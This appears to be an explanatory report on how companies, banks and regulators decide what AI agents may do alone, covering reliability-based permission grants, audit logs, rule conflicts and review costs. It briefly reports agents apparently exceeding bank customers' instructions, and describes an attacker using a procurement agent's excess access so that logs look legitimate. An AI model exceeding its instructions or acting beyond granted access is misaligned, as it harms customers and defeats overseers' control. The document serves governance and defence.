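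AWS does use reliability in two optional designs. One is the graduated-autonomy scheme, where an agent's score determines its tier. The other is in a conference talk. *Implementing Human-in-the-Loop controls for multi-agent AI systems* advises starting with many human checks and removing them as evidence accumulates. If records from a meaningful volume of real traffic show that the system works as expected, an operator can reduce oversight "for that class of action", which amounts to action-level permission. For small refunds, a meaningful volume would be at least the 598 clean uses worked out earlier. The talk's advice also allows an operator to stop reviewing when the agent's confidence is consistently high, but this is much weaker evidence unless someone has checked that confidence against the agent's results.

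AWS's oversight guidance still sorts actions by impact and reversibility, and Microsoft's only comparable feature is the set of trust tiers in its separate governance toolkit. An organisation that follows either company's standard advice will therefore grant access based on assessed risk.

### How far practice has got

In October 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reported a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 70% said they let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. 84% said they could see how AI systems reach data and other systems, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes.

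An operator can't calculate a failure rate for actions it can't audit, so about half of these organisations could not yet apply the proposal to everything their agents do. They might still be able to apply it to some actions. For example, a retailer with a complete log of refunds can judge how reliably an agent issues them, even if it has no record of its coding agent's shell commands.

Respondents mostly agreed that limiting what AI can reach matters more than predicting every threat. But when they named their two main controls, a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common choice. Raghu Nandakumara, a vice-president at the security company Illumio, says this is because defining a new agent's limits is hard, and companies put it off until they understand the agent better, which rarely happens. Illumio has a commercial interest in this explanation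 because it sells products that restrict connections between systems.

Other vendors report similar gaps, though each sells a remedy for the problem it measured. Cequence found that 94% of enterprises trust that their agents don't have too much access, while 33% enforce limits on that access. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, which covered more than 300 security executives, fewer than half could say with confidence where their agents were and what the agents were allowed to do.

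A company could answer "yes" if it let an agent take a single minor action alone, so the 70% figure doesn't show that most companies let agents do anything important alone. Darktrace asked security professionals more narrowly about teams that respond to attacks: 14% let AI take some corrective action independently, and 70% required a person's approval.

### JPMorgan and other people's agents

The controls described so far are for agents that a company runs itself, but some companies also restrict outside agents. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, announced that the bank would not let outside agents into customers' accounts because they were too risky for clients and the bank. Hong (2026), in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, quotes a spokesperson who described the policy more exactly, saying that JPMorgan blocks third-party agents that try to access accounts with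 a customer's banking credentials but still supports data sharing that the customer authorises through open-banking providers. Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, reports that other large US banks are imposing restrictions too.

Specific incidents may have prompted JPMorgan's decision. According to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026), Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded customers' instructions, though Reuters could not immediately verify this.

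The refusal depends more on how agents log in than on a judgement of agents as a whole. An agent with a customer's password looks like the customer, so the bank can't give it a lower transfer limit or keep a record of its mistakes. Sharing data through an open-banking provider avoids this, because the agent can read balances without being able to move money. JPMorgan has therefore separated reading from acting without measuring any agent's reliability.

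Scalable Capital, a German bank, divides actions more finely. Since August its customers have been able to use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse portfolios, set up savings plans and place trades. Customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

A bank that wanted evidence about an outside agent would first need to recognise it. Meta, whose Muse agent helps people manage their finances, is developing a standard with the customer-service company Sierra for how a personal agent identifies itself and gets the customer's permission. Even with such a standard, the bank could not control when the developer changed the agent's model, so its record of the agent's failures might never grow long enough to be useful.

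### Official guidance and the law

The Five Eyes guidance released on 1 May by the US cyber agency (CISA, 2026) comes closest to official support for the proposal. It recommends a policy decision for each request, narrow permissions and human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. Operators should begin with little access and use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen or withdraw it.

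The agencies don't set a failure rate or a number of trials. They also warn that current evaluations can miss critical problems and only partly reflect real use, which makes reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". That is hard to reconcile with their advice to widen access based on evaluations, so they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A 40 dollar refund might qualify, but they list deleting a critical record as an example of an action that needs approval. The guidance has no legal force.

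NIST is at an earlier stage. In a February paper, Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent can prove its authority for a particular action, and how to tie each action to a person's authorisation. They did not ask how reliable an agent should be before it gets access. Their project covers agents inside companies and leaves external agents from untrusted sources, the problem JPMorgan faces, for later. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and, according to its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, is still taking comments.

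The EU's AI Act creates legal duties, but only for some systems. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to trust it automatically, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires makers to declare how accurate the system is, so they must measure its reliability as a whole, though not for each action. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that only refunds lamps would probably fall outside both groups, but one that decides who may buy on credit could well be covered.

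### Who answers for a grant that proves wrong

The retailer's agent could pass its trial, get permission for small refunds and then pay 200 of them wrongly. Nandakumara argues that regulators and courts consistently hold the organisation that deployed an agent responsible, not the vendor. Within the company, he would hold the business leader who approved the use accountable for the result, and the head of security accountable for the agent's limits and how quickly staff can stop it. He says financial regulators in Britain and Australia expect a named person to be accountable for what AI does. This is one vendor's reading of the law, and a contract could still let the retailer recover some of its loss from the model's supplier.

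Naming one person in advance is sensible, but the retailer also needs to know what went wrong.

| Why the refunds were wrong | What would reveal it | Who should answer inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passed a sound trial by luck | The trial's uses and failures, and the limit chosen | The manager who accepted that limit |
| The clerk approved bad refunds during the trial | A second check of a sample | Whoever ran the trial |
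| Someone typed 50,000 cents instead of 5,000 | The approved limit, next to the rule in force | The team that maintains the rules |
| The vendor replaced the model | The versions in the log and in the evaluation record | The agent's owner |
| An attacker stole the agent's credential | Where each call came from | The head of security |

The retailer should show the manager some leniency in the first row's case, since even a sound trial sometimes passes a bad agent. If it punished managers every time a well-supported grant went wrong, they would soon stop granting permissions. It should judge the decision by the evidence the manager had at the time, which requires a record of that evidence.

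An accurate log can also mislead. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an attacker uses a procurement agent's excessive access to change contracts and approve payments. Every entry appears under the trusted agent's name, so the records look legitimate and the company is slow to notice. When several agents share a task, their separate logs may not show which one caused an error. The agencies therefore recommend keeping a single log of all exchanges between agents and requiring human approval to delete log records.

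### The cost of hundreds of grants

If the company with ten code repositories holds all 200 of its possible grants and spends ten minutes reviewing each one every quarter, the reviews take about 133 hours a year. At 60 dollars an hour for a reviewer, they cost 8,000 dollars.

Collecting the evidence costs much more than the paperwork. If the company requires 149 clean uses for every grant again each time it changes models, it needs 29,800 supervised uses. Checking them would cost $7,450 at 25 cents each, the price of checking a simple refund, but $298,000 if each check means ten minutes of reading code. Replaying old cases or pooling evidence from similar repositories can reduce this cost, at some risk.

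Expiry dates also create work. If each of the 200 records lasts six months, 400 expire in a year, more than one every working day. An overlooked renewal interrupts the agent's work, which is safer than leaving the permission in force, but a company that suffers many interruptions will be tempted to set later expiry dates.

With attributes, a few rules can refer to 200 evaluation records, so the company doesn't need a separate rule for each grant. The rules it does have can still conflict. In an example from AWS, one rule allows gold customers refunds under 100 dollars, and another forbids refunds under 500 dollars to gold and platinum customers. The second rule blocks every refund the first was meant to allow. A set of 200 rules has 19,900 pairs, too many for a person to check. Cedar's analysis software can find these conflicts by treating the rules as mathematical formulas.

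The software can also show what a change to a rule would do. In another of AWS's examples, a rule allows bulk discounts except on limited editions. Someone changes the exception so that it covers limited editions only in orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited editions now gets the discount, even though the extra condition looks stricter. The software reports that the new rule is more permissive.

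Rules that depend on earlier calls lose this protection. According to InfoQ (2026), AWS put them in a separate language, Dogwood, because its analysis tools can't handle them. InfoQ also notes that agents make calls in parallel, so a rule that works for calls in sequence may fail when they overlap. For instance, if 50 dollars of the day's cap remain, two 40-dollar refunds might both pass the check before either counts against the cap. Companies can at least test such a rule first, using a mode described in AWS's *Temporal policies* in which the gateway records the rule's decisions without enforcing them.

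The retailer can limit the number of grants by leaving rare actions to a person. On the figures above, four reviews a year cost 40 dollars per grant. If each use of a grant saves 25 cents, the agent must use it 160 times a year to cover the cost of its reviews, excluding any audits.
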